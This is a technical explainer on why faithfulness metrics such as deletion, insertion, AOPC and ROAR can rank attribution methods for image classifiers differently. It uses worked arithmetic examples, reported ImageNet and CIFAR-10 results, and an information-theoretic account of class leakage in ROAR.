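# Why faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods differently

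## Attribution maps, faithfulness scores and how two scores can disagree

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it mattered to that output. The features may be pixels, words or table columns. The full set of numbers is the attribution map. For photographs, people usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture, with red where the numbers are high. If a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", the map should be red on whatever led the classifier to that label.

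Different attribution methods often return different maps for the same photograph and network. To choose between them, researchers use faithfulness metrics, which are formulas that turn a map and the model's responses into a score. But on the same model and images, one metric may rank method A above method B while another ranks it below. Part of this conflict follows from simple arithmetic, which one can work out on paper before running any network.

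### How the methods compute their maps

Here, f(x) is the model's output for one class, given the input x. Seven attribution methods appear often in the comparisons. Fel (2024) gives formulas for all seven in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models.

- Gradient saliency takes the size of the gradient, |∇f(x)|, which is how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel.
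- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value, x · ∇f(x).
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input r (usually all zeros) to x, then multiplies the average by x − r.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of x, each with a little random noise on top.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's number is the change in output when that feature joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join.
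- Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. It takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
- RISE, from *RISE* by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), covers the image with thousands of random masks that each hide about half of it. A pixel's number is the average output over the masks that left it visible.

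Gradient saliency measures how the model's output responds to very small changes in the input, while RISE measures how it responds when half the image is masked, so the two are unlikely to always mark the same pixels.

### Faithfulness and how to score it

Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an attribution map reflects what the model relied on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a faithful method as one that gives high values to features whose removal greatly lowers the output, and low values to features whose removal changes it little. Whether the map looks right to a person is a separate matter. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "car" partly because of the road the car is on. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn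 box around the car will give it a lower score.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that a real test of a metric would need true attribution maps, which are what attribution methods are meant to estimate. Nobody has these maps to settle a conflict between two metrics, so researchers instead remove the features a map marks as important and observe the model's output.

A network needs a number in every position, so a removed pixel has to be replaced with another value, called the fill value. This can be grey, black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, a blurred copy of the picture, or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. Any of these can produce an image unlike the ones in the training data (an out-of-distribution image), and then the output may partly reflect how unusual the image is rather than the missing information.

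There are two natural orders for the removal. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts with the feature that has the highest number in the map. Least relevant first (LeRF) starts from the other end. The same orders appear in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) under the names MIF and LIF, for most and least important first. Suppose the input has d features. Most of the scores then need only these quantities:

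- M(k) is the output after the fill value has replaced the k most relevant features.
- L(k) is the output after it has replaced the k least relevant features.
- I(k) is the output for an input that holds the fill value everywhere except at the k most relevant features.

| Score | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | mean of M(k) over k = 0 … d | lower |
| Insertion | mean of I(k) over k = 0 … d | higher |
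| AOPC in MoRF order | mean of f(x) − M(k) over k = 0 … K | higher |
| AOPC in LeRF order | mean of f(x) − L(k) over k = 0 … K | lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation, over random sets S of features, between the sum of the map's values in S and f(x) − f(x with S filled) | higher, at most 1 |
| ROAR | accuracy of a new model trained after removal of the most relevant pixels | lower |

Deletion and insertion in this form come from Petsiuk and colleagues. For deletion they remove a batch of pixels, record the class probability, remove the next batch, and carry on until nothing of the image remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map finds the decisive pixels early, so the curve drops early and the area is small. Insertion runs the other way, from an empty picture to the full one, and a good map makes the curve climb early. (The area under a curve and the mean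 over its steps differ only by constants that are the same for every map, so they rank maps identically. The worked examples below use means because they are easier to check.)

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, predates the deletion score. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours in MoRF order, repeated this ten times to even out the randomness, and averaged the drop in output over 5,040 images per dataset. If such a run continues until the whole image has been replaced, AOPC in MoRF order equals f(x) minus the deletion score, so the two rank maps identically. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, which cover 15.7% of the image, so their AOPC tests only the highest-ranked regions of each map.

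Faithfulness correlation has more than one version. Fel describes one that replaces random sets of a fixed size, often 20% of the features. Tomsett and colleagues replace one pixel at a time and correlate each pixel's value in the map with the resulting drop in the model's output. Both versions depend on the values in the map, whereas deletion, insertion and AOPC depend only on their order. If all the values in a map are positive, squaring them can change its faithfulness correlation but not its deletion score.

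ROAR (Remove and Retrain) requires the most computation. It computes a map for every image in the dataset, replaces the marked pixels, trains a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the method marked the informative pixels, the new model should do badly. Tomsett and colleagues note that ROAR can score a method as a whole but not a single map. It also has a known flaw called class information leakage, in which the new model may infer the class from the shape of the removed area.

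Spearman correlation can measure how far two metrics agree by comparing their rankings. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6 Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. Two metrics can have a high correlation and both be wrong.

### Insertion is the LeRF curve read backwards

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) calls insertion "a symmetric metric" and adapts both the insertion and deletion scores to object detectors. The two scores are symmetric, but the symmetry needs explaining.

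Removing the 70 least relevant pixels from a 100-pixel image leaves the 30 most relevant on a background of fill. Inserting the 30 most relevant pixels into a background of fill produces the same image, so the model's output is the same. In general, I(k) = L(d − k), where I(k) is the output after inserting the k most relevant of d pixels and L(k) is the output after removing the k least relevant. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve reversed, and the area under it is the same. This makes insertion equal to f(x) minus the full-length AOPC in LeRF order, just as deletion is f(x) minus the full-length AOPC in MoRF order, so the four scores amount to two.

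All of this assumes one fill value, but common practice uses two. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant grey level but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Inserting pixels on a plain canvas gives the visible area sharp edges, and an oval area may make the classifier predict "balloon". A blurred canvas softens those edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method they tried. Blur fails for deletion because a good classifier can usually infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the output hardly falls.

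Later authors kept insertion and deletion as they were, with a different fill for each. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who study saliency maps in the hidden layers of image classifiers, run the original implementation, with grey for deletion and blur for insertion. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the two fills separate symbols in its formal definitions, α for insertion and β for deletion. The insertion curve is still a LeRF curve, but it comes from a different experiment than the deletion curve because the fills differ.

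### When the two scores have to agree

There is one kind of model on which deletion and insertion cannot conflict. Call a model additive if each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others:

f(x) = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ), with one term for each feature i

Let r be the fully filled input, the picture with nothing of the original left. At step k the map splits the features into a top group of k and the rest. In the deletion run the top group holds the fill and the rest hold their original values. In the insertion run it is the other way round. So between them the two runs contain every feature once at its original value and once at the fill. Add the outputs and the grouping drops out:

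M(k) + I(k) = f(x) + f(r), at every step k

Averaged over the steps, insertion + deletion = f(x) + f(r) for every map. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the map, so if map A beats map B on insertion by 0.05, it also beats B on deletion by 0.05. The same holds for averages over many images, because each image has the same total under every map.

If the two scores conflict when both use full runs and the same fill value, the features must interact, meaning that the output is not additive in them. If the fill values differ, they may be causing the conflict instead.

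Using different fills for deletion and insertion can make the two scores disagree, even when the model has no interactions. Let deletion use grey and insertion use blur. The same addition now gives f(x) plus the output for a mixed image, which is grey on the k pixels that the map ranks highest and blurred everywhere else, so the sum depends on the map. Suppose an additive model gets 0.5 from a patch of blue sky and 0.3 from a cat's whiskers. Grey removes both contributions. Blur removes the whiskers' contribution but lowers the sky's only to 0.45, since a blurred sky is still blue. Averaged over the three states (zero, one or two patches changed), a map that ranks the sky first gets 0.37 on deletion and 0.58 on insertion, while a map that ranks the whiskers first gets 0.43 and 0.67. The sky-first map is therefore better on deletion, where lower is better, but worse on insertion, where higher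 is better.

Stopping the runs early can also break the guarantee. It still holds if deletion and insertion stop after the same number of steps, because the identity holds at each step. But the first steps of a LeRF run correspond to the last steps of an insertion run, so an AOPC that stops at 15% tests the top of the map in MoRF order and the bottom in LeRF order. A map can be good at the top and bad at the bottom, so truncated MoRF and LeRF scores can conflict even on an additive model with one fill.

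Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then use a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so it isn't additive even if the logit is. Once the classifier is 98% sure of a class, further evidence can raise that probability by at most 2 percentage points.

This is enough to produce a conflict. For example, a two-class model might have a logit (the difference between its two raw scores) of −2 on the fully filled input, with three features that independently add 4, 3 and 2 to the logit. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

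| Order, by contribution | Insertion on the logit | Deletion on the logit | Insertion on the probability | Deletion on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.711 | 0.650 |

On the logit, the insertion and deletion scores necessarily add up to 5 in each row, and the two imperfect orders tie. On the probability, the order 4, 2, 3 is better on insertion and the order 3, 4, 2 is better on deletion. The correct order still scores best on both. This always holds in a two-class model with an additive logit, because the correct order gives the highest logit at every insertion step and the lowest at every deletion step. Here the softmax changes only the ranking among incorrect maps. That still matters, because real attribution maps are presumably all somewhat wrong, and the metrics are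 meant to rank them.

### Three features, and no correct order

Even this reassurance fails when features interact. For example, a model might have three features, a, b and c. Its output is 0.6 if a or b is present (having both adds nothing), plus 0.4 if c is present. In an animal classifier, a and b could be the two eyes and c the tail.

Take a map that ranks the features a, c, b. In insertion, the output starts at 0, rises to 0.6 when a is added and to 1.0 when c is added, and stays at 1.0 when b is added. The mean over the four states is 0.65. In deletion, the output starts at 1.0. Removing a changes nothing because b is still there. Removing c lowers the output to 0.6, and removing b lowers it to 0. The mean is again 0.65.

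Another map ranks them c, a, b. Its insertion values are 0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0, with a mean of 0.60, and its deletion values are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, with a mean of 0.55. So the order a, c, b is better on insertion (0.65 against 0.60), and c, a, b is better on deletion (0.55 against 0.65).

Since a and b are interchangeable, only one other order is left to try, the one with c last.

| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sum |
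|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| c, a, b | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| a, b, c | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

The order with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score. The Spearman correlation between the insertion and deletion rankings is −0.5. It covers all three distinct maps, so it is not an estimate from a small sample.

Both winning orders correctly describe what this model relies on. The fastest way to restore the output from an empty input is to add one eye, then the tail, and leave the second eye for last. Removing the tail first destroys the output fastest, because the tail is the only feature without a substitute. The model therefore has no single order of importance, but an attribution map can give only one.

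Attribution methods have the same problem when they compute attributions. Covering one feature at a time gives a and b a value of 0 and c a value of 0.4. Showing one feature at a time gives a and b 0.6 each and c 0.4. Shapley values split the 0.6 between a and b, so each gets 0.3, less than c. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives a realistic example. In a photograph of a face, covering only one eye or only the mouth may barely change the output, while covering both the eye and the mouth may change it a great deal.

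### The conflict on a real network with one fill value

*RISE* made the first comparison with the deletion and insertion scores, and the two agreed. It scored four methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The methods were RISE, Grad-CAM, a sliding window that covers one square at a time, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly covered images. On both networks, both scores ranked RISE first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and the sliding window, even though one score hid pixels with grey and the other with blur.

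Novello and colleagues got a different result. They scored eleven methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using black as the fill for both scores and continuing each run until the whole image was black. One of the methods, HSIC, is their own. It hides random patches and measures the statistical dependence between each patch's presence and the output. The table below gives their ResNet50 figures for seven of the methods, plus a column that adds the two scores. Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs.

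| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.586 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.668 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.127 | 0.379 | 0.506 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 0.524 |
| Gradient times input | 0.153 | 0.363 | 0.516 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.158 | 0.357 | 0.515 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 0.665 |

HSIC has the best deletion score and RISE has the best insertion score. Kernel SHAP is last on deletion but nearly tied with second place on insertion. Across the seven methods, the Spearman correlation between the two scores is 0.57, so the rankings are related but far from the same. Both scores use the same fill, so different fills can't be the reason they differ. If the output were additive, the two scores would have the same sum for every method, but the sums in the last column run from 0.506 to 0.668, and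 the error bars on the individual scores are about 0.01 or less.

So the output is not additive, and the conflict comes from interactions in the broad sense. We can't tell from the table where they arise. Novello and colleagues compute their maps from the logit but score them on the probability after the softmax, so some of the spread may come from the softmax's flattening effect and some from real interactions between parts of the image.

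They explain the disagreement by the shape of the maps, since HSIC maps are sharp and RISE maps are spread out. A map scores better on deletion if it locates the decisive region precisely, and better on insertion if it also brings in secondary evidence early. To check this, they changed only the grid on which HSIC hides patches, keeping the same fill and a smaller network, MobileNetV2, throughout. Averaged over 27 runs, going from a 6 × 6 grid to a 10 × 10 grid, which sharpens the map, improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 and worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

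The three-feature model behaves the same way. Let a and b be neighbouring patches on the same part of the animal, and c a patch somewhere else. The order a, b, c then corresponds to the sharp map, which ranks both patches from one region first, and a, c, b corresponds to the spread-out map. The sharp map scores better on deletion (0.60 against 0.65) and the spread-out map scores better on insertion (0.65 against 0.55). Redundancy between neighbouring patches would produce the ResNet50 figures, but this model doesn't show that it causes them.

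Novello and colleagues conclude that deletion is the better score, since insertion starts from a black picture that is far from any photograph. Fel, Cadene and colleagues (2021) had argued the same in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They note that the first few steps largely determine both scores, and that those steps happen near the fill image for insertion but near the original for deletion. This argument has some force for out-of-distribution images. It doesn't help with the three features, where the scores would conflict even if every combination were an ordinary input. Staying close to the original also has a drawback there. Removing a changes nothing while b is still in place, so a looks worthless at the first step of a deletion run, even though it can supply 0.6 of the output on its own.

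## A CIFAR-10 network on which the two removal orders reversed the ranking

On ResNet50, different methods ranked first under deletion and insertion, but the two rankings were still similar. Tomsett and colleagues found a sharper conflict in a much smaller network. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, the map that ranked first in MoRF order ranked last in LeRF order. One of the two best maps in LeRF order came from an edge detector, which does not use the network.

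### One network and five kinds of map

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Tomsett and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, with six convolutional layers and one classification layer, which classified 86% of the test images correctly. They used a single model so that they could study the metrics in depth without the added complication of differences between models.

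They compared four attribution methods. Gradient saliency and gradient times input work as described earlier. SHAP here means DeepSHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks. Deep Taylor decomposition distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The network has no bias terms (the constants that a network normally adds at each layer). On such a network, gradient times input gives the same map as ε-LRP, another method that passes the score backwards, so the results below for gradient times input also apply to ε-LRP. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists this equivalence.

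The fifth map comes from a Sobel filter, which marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. Its maps look a lot like those of some attribution methods, but they would be the same for any network, trained or untrained, so a faithfulness metric should ideally rank it near the bottom.

Two of the four attribution methods, gradient saliency and deep Taylor decomposition, give only zero or positive values. The other two, gradient times input and SHAP, also give negative values to pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class.

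Tomsett and colleagues scored all five maps with AOPC in both orders, using the probability of the network's top class as the output. They replaced one pixel at a time and stopped at 100 pixels, about 10% of the image. One pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, close to the share that a 9 × 9 patch covers in an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. They ran everything with two fill values, the dataset's mean colour and random colours. They also removed pixels in 100 random orders per image, and any useful map ought to beat the average score of these orders.

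Runs this short can conflict even on an additive model, so a conflict here does not prove that the pixels interact.

### Who won in each order

| Map | MoRF, mean colour | MoRF, random colours | LeRF, either fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | first | behind SHAP | last |
| SHAP | behind gradient times input | first | third |
| Gradient saliency | level with deep Taylor | ahead of deep Taylor | fourth |
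| Deep Taylor decomposition | level with gradient saliency | behind gradient saliency | in the top two |
| Edge detector | low | low | in the top two |

(Tomsett and colleagues name the other places under LeRF, which leaves fourth for gradient saliency.)

The methods at the top and bottom of the ranking change places, but SHAP falls only to the middle. Chance can't explain the reversal, because with 10,000 images the confidence intervals around the average scores are so narrow that they barely show in the plots.

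The fill value also matters in MoRF order, where it determines whether gradient times input or SHAP scores better. Mean fill may simply suit gradient times input. Tomsett and colleagues standardise the images, so the mean colour is 0 at every position. Gradient times input is then the first-order estimate of how much the output drops when a pixel is set to 0, which is exactly what mean fill does.

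If that estimate were any good, gradient times input should also get a high faithfulness correlation with mean fill. Tomsett and colleagues computed their single-pixel version of that score on 100 randomly chosen pixel positions, the same for every image. The average was close to zero for every method with both fills, and lowest for the edge detector. So the match between map and fill is at best a small part of the explanation. The near-zero averages also suggest a problem with the maps or with the score, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

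### Why an edge detector does well in LeRF order

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal, one of which involves flat areas of colour. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large, even patches such as sky or a plain wall, and deep Taylor decomposition does much the same. When LeRF removal sets part of such a patch to the mean colour, the picture loses little that would help to tell a ship from a truck, so the output hardly drops and the map gets a good score.

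The same tendency is a disadvantage under mean fill when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first (MoRF). If every pixel along the outline of a dark ship against a pale sky changes to the average colour, the picture still contains a line in the shape of the ship. The contrast is different, but the network can presumably still use the edge. MoRF removal then barely lowers the output, and the map gets a bad score even if the network did rely on the outline.

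Part of this account can be checked within the experiment. Random colours break up an edge better than a single colour does, so edge-like maps should score better in MoRF order with random fill, and both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did. The results fit the explanation for flat areas less well. Random colours add speckle to a plain sky, which is hardly harmless, yet the LeRF ranking stayed the same. This network seems to tolerate both smooth and noisy damage in flat areas, or at least to tolerate it better than damage elsewhere.

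The edge detector arguably deserves its LeRF score. When LeRF removes only 10% of the image, a map only has to identify a hundred pixels that the network can do without, and plain background may well be the right choice. A map can identify those pixels correctly even if it wasn't computed from the network.

I think this defence is right about the individual map and wrong about the metric.

The edge detector would return the same map for a network that recognised ships by the blue around them, and for that network the map would be badly wrong. On the CIFAR-10 network, a LeRF score this shallow can't show whether a map reflects the network or what photographs are generally like. Tomsett and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a new metric to look for ways to trick it, and they give the edge detector's LeRF score as an example.

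### Negative values and very confident predictions

The other suggested cause involves maps with negative values. LeRF removes pixels in order of signed value, so it starts with the most negative pixels rather than those closest to zero. With an edge map, it first removes the pixels marked as irrelevant, but with a SHAP map it first removes those marked as evidence against the class and reaches the neutral pixels somewhere in the middle.

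If the negative values are correct, removing those pixels should raise the output. But on 59% of the test images, the network already gave its top class a probability above 0.99, which could hardly rise further. Gradient times input and SHAP both did worse than random removal in LeRF order.

A two-class model shows how this can happen to a map that is mostly right. If the logit is 5, the probability is 0.993. Removing a group of pixels that was lowering the logit by 1 raises the probability by 0.004. Removing a group that the map wrongly marks as negative, and that was raising the logit by 1, lowers the probability by 0.011. A map that gets two groups right for every one it gets wrong therefore has a small net loss. If the logit is 0.5, the probability is 0.62, and the same removals raise it by 0.20 and lower it by 0.24, so the same map has a large net gain. Random removal mostly removes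 pixels that have little influence, so it loses less on the confident images.

Tomsett and colleagues checked this on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. On these images, the methods with negative values had better LeRF scores than random removal. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't establish that the reversal goes away, because they don't compare these methods with the edge detector on the same images. These images probably also differ from the rest in other ways.

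This doesn't explain gradient saliency's low rank in LeRF order. Gradient saliency has no negative values, yet it ranks below SHAP, which is already worse than random.

Another possible explanation is that the negative values are simply wrong. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (2020) presents a method trained with a loss that takes account of sign. The method has the best MoRF and LeRF curves in the paper's comparison, and the paper's explanation for the LeRF result is that its method gets the negative attributions right while the others fail. This explanation deserves some caution because it comes from a paper promoting its own method. If it is correct, the signed maps deserved their poor LeRF results. Both explanations could hold, since a map can have some wrong signs and also get no credit for the right ones. Scoring the logit, which has no ceiling, would help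 to separate them.

### Reading the correlations in the right direction

Tomsett and colleagues also measured how far the metrics agree from image to image. For each method, they computed the Spearman correlation between its scores under two metrics across all the test images. AOPC is taken at 100 pixels, with mean fill unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Pair of scores | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector | Sign that means agreement |
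|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 | plus |
| Faithfulness correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 | minus |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 | minus |
| MoRF with random colours and MoRF with mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 | plus |

The last column matters for reading these values because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order. The 0.77 for SHAP therefore means that the images on which SHAP does well by one order are mostly those on which it does badly by the other. Likewise, the small negative values between faithfulness correlation and LeRF indicate weak agreement.

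The simplest explanation for an image scoring high in both orders is that the network's classification of it is fragile. The probability then falls a long way whichever pixels are removed first, which gives a good MoRF score and a bad LeRF score regardless of the attribution map. Two other results also suggest this. Across images, the MoRF scores of different attribution methods have average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 when the edge detector is excluded. Images of frogs also generally got better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than images of other classes.

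However, fragility would affect every method, and the correlations differ a lot between methods. They are 0.53 and 0.77 for the two methods with negative values, and at most 0.28 for the rest. The bottom end of an edge map is plain background, but both ends of a signed map may consist of pixels that the network is sensitive to. Removing either end would then do damage, which would explain the higher correlations.

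The rankings were also unstable across images. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the methods rank identically on every image and 0 when the rankings are random, never exceeded 0.48, below the usual threshold of about 0.65.

### Whether other networks show the same conflict

These results come from one small network, one dataset and five kinds of map. Tomsett and colleagues say that they show what can go wrong with these metrics, not what generally does. They had also tried to build images with known correct attribution maps, but this worked only with very simple models, whose results did not carry over to more complex ones.

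Other studies also found conflict between the two orders. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe MoRF and LeRF results as often highly contradictory. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found no strong agreement between the two orders on any of nine combinations of dataset and network.

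*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert et al., 2022), a larger study, seems to point the other way. It extended the checks to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Like Tomsett and colleagues, it found that most metrics correlate only weakly with one another, but its MoRF and LeRF scores had strong negative correlations. It concludes that the two orders give largely the same information and that a benchmark can save time by using only one.

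A negative correlation between the MoRF and LeRF scores can mean either agreement or conflict, depending on whether the MoRF score was flipped first. Gevaert and colleagues define both scores as the area under the output curve, so a good map has a low MoRF score and a high LeRF score. If they correlated these raw scores, a negative value means the two removal orders agree, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. If they first flipped the MoRF score so that higher is always better, a negative value means the same conflict that Tomsett and colleagues found.

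There is some reason to suspect a sign flip. Gevaert and colleagues score the logit, and an image that starts with a large logit will tend to keep a large one under both removal orders, at least while no more than 15% of its pixels are gone. The raw scores should therefore correlate positively, and a strong negative correlation is easier to explain if one of the scores has changed sign. So this study shouldn't count as evidence for either side, and it can't settle whether the ceiling on the probability caused the trouble with negative values.

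The advice to drop one order is also flawed because these correlations are computed across images within one method, while a benchmark ranks methods. Two scores can rise and fall together across images, for reasons such as fragility, and still rank the methods differently.

Gevaert and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP beat DeepSHAP and related methods on some metrics and lost to them on others. They suggest this may be because Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP mark coarse regions, while the gradient-based methods mark scattered single pixels.

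*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) uses a picture of a ship under the sky to illustrate how grain could make the two removal orders rank maps differently. One map marks scattered pixels across the picture, and the other marks a compact area. MoRF removal with the compact map can take out a whole part, such as the ship's outline, so accuracy drops and the compact map scores better. LeRF removal with the compact map takes out the entire sky, but with the scattered map it leaves some of every part in place, so accuracy holds up and the scattered map scores better. This matches what Novello and colleagues found with sharp and spread-out maps on ImageNet.

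Gradient times input gives grainy, scattered maps, so by the ship example it should do well in LeRF order and poorly in MoRF order. On the CIFAR-10 network it did the opposite, coming last in LeRF order and, with mean fill, first in MoRF order. The method's negative values may have outweighed the effect of grain, but Tomsett and colleagues did not test this by sorting the pixels by absolute value.

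## Class information in the shape of the removed pixels

Tomsett and colleagues kept one network fixed. ROAR trains a new one on the altered images, which allows class information leakage. If the removed area is ship-shaped in every ship picture and frog-shaped in every frog picture, the new network can tell them apart by shape alone, and accuracy stays high although the ship and the frog are gone. Rong and colleagues named this flaw and derived where it enters the score.

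### The score as a sum of three terms

The derivation uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the class C is its entropy, H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c). Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 have 3.32 bits. H(C|x) is the average uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing x, so the mutual information is I(x;C) = H(C) − H(C|x).

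Let M be the binary mask of the pixels that ROAR removes, and let x′ be the image with those pixels replaced by the fill value. The new classifier receives only x′, so the accuracy it can reach depends on the mutual information I(x′;C), which a good map makes small in MoRF order.

Now suppose that someone learns both the mask and the altered image. The total information about the class is the same whichever comes first:

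I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) = I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Moving the last term to the other side gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

- The evaluation outcome, I(x′;C), is the class information in the altered image, which sets the accuracy that ROAR can report.
- The feature information, I(C;x′|M), is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask.
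- The mask information, I(C;M), is what the mask reveals about the class without any pixel values.
- The mitigator, I(C;M|x′), is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

Leakage occurs when the mask information is larger than the mitigator. The worst case is a fill value that never occurs in the original pictures. Anyone can then recover the mask from x′ by looking for that value, so H(M|x′) = 0. The mitigator lies between 0 and H(M|x′), so it is also 0, and the outcome is the feature information plus all of the mask information.

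### One object, left or right

Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Both answers are equally likely, and the background is empty. A perfect attribution map marks exactly the object's pixels, and ROAR removes all of them.

If the fill is visible against the background, the hole is on the left in every "left" picture and on the right in every "right" picture, so the mask information is 1 bit. The feature information is 0 because the remaining pixels add nothing. The mitigator is also 0 because the hole is visible. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the retrained classifier gets 100% accuracy. Under MoRF, a good map should make accuracy fall, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

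If the fill matches the background, the hole disappears. Anyone who could see the mask could still identify the class, so the mitigator is 1 bit and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Accuracy falls to 50%, the correct score for this map. The table also includes two bad maps for comparison.

| Removed area | Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
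| The object | visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The object | matches the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The same empty strip in every picture | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| An empty patch on the side opposite the object | either | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

With a visible fill, the perfect map ties with both bad ones. With a hidden fill it beats them.

The last row shows a weakness in the terminology. Rong and colleagues say an evaluation should estimate feature information. But a map that always marks the empty side has a feature information of 0, the same as the perfect map, because its mask already determines the class and the object, though still visible, adds nothing new. The definition therefore counts the 100% score as leakage, even though that score is fair for a map that missed the object. In the table, the outcome under a hidden mask separates good maps from bad ones,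 while feature information alone does not.

*Hide&Seek* (2026), which presents a feature selection method, argues that leakage is impossible if the removed features are filled with a random draw from the values they would naturally have, given the remaining features. This rule fails on the left-or-right pictures. Every picture contains one object, so when the rest of the picture is empty, the fill has to put the object back, and the retrained classifier gets 100% again. The argument in *Hide&Seek* assumes that the set of kept features is fixed, but an attribution map chooses a different set for each image, and here the choice depends on the class.

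Leakage raises accuracy in both removal orders, which worsens a map's score in MoRF and improves it in LeRF. Rong and colleagues give a LeRF example in which a map removes pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map is not a sensible measure of importance, but it gets the best possible score because the retrained classifier can infer the class from where the pixels are missing. If two methods differ mainly in how much their masks leak, the leakier one will therefore rank higher in LeRF and lower in MoRF. Leakage can't have reversed the ranking on Tomsett and colleagues' network in this way, since nobody retrained that network on masked images.

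### How much the masks leak on CIFAR-10

To test whether real attribution methods leak class information, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, where it classified 84.5% of the test images correctly. They then computed maps with eight methods. Two were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. The other six combined each of these two with one of three forms of SmoothGrad, which computes maps for noisy copies of the image. The usual form averages these maps, and the other two average their squares or take their variance.

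Mutual information takes too much computation to calculate for whole images, so the experiment used classification accuracy as a stand-in. Another ResNet-18 was trained on the masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the averaged version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for full images.

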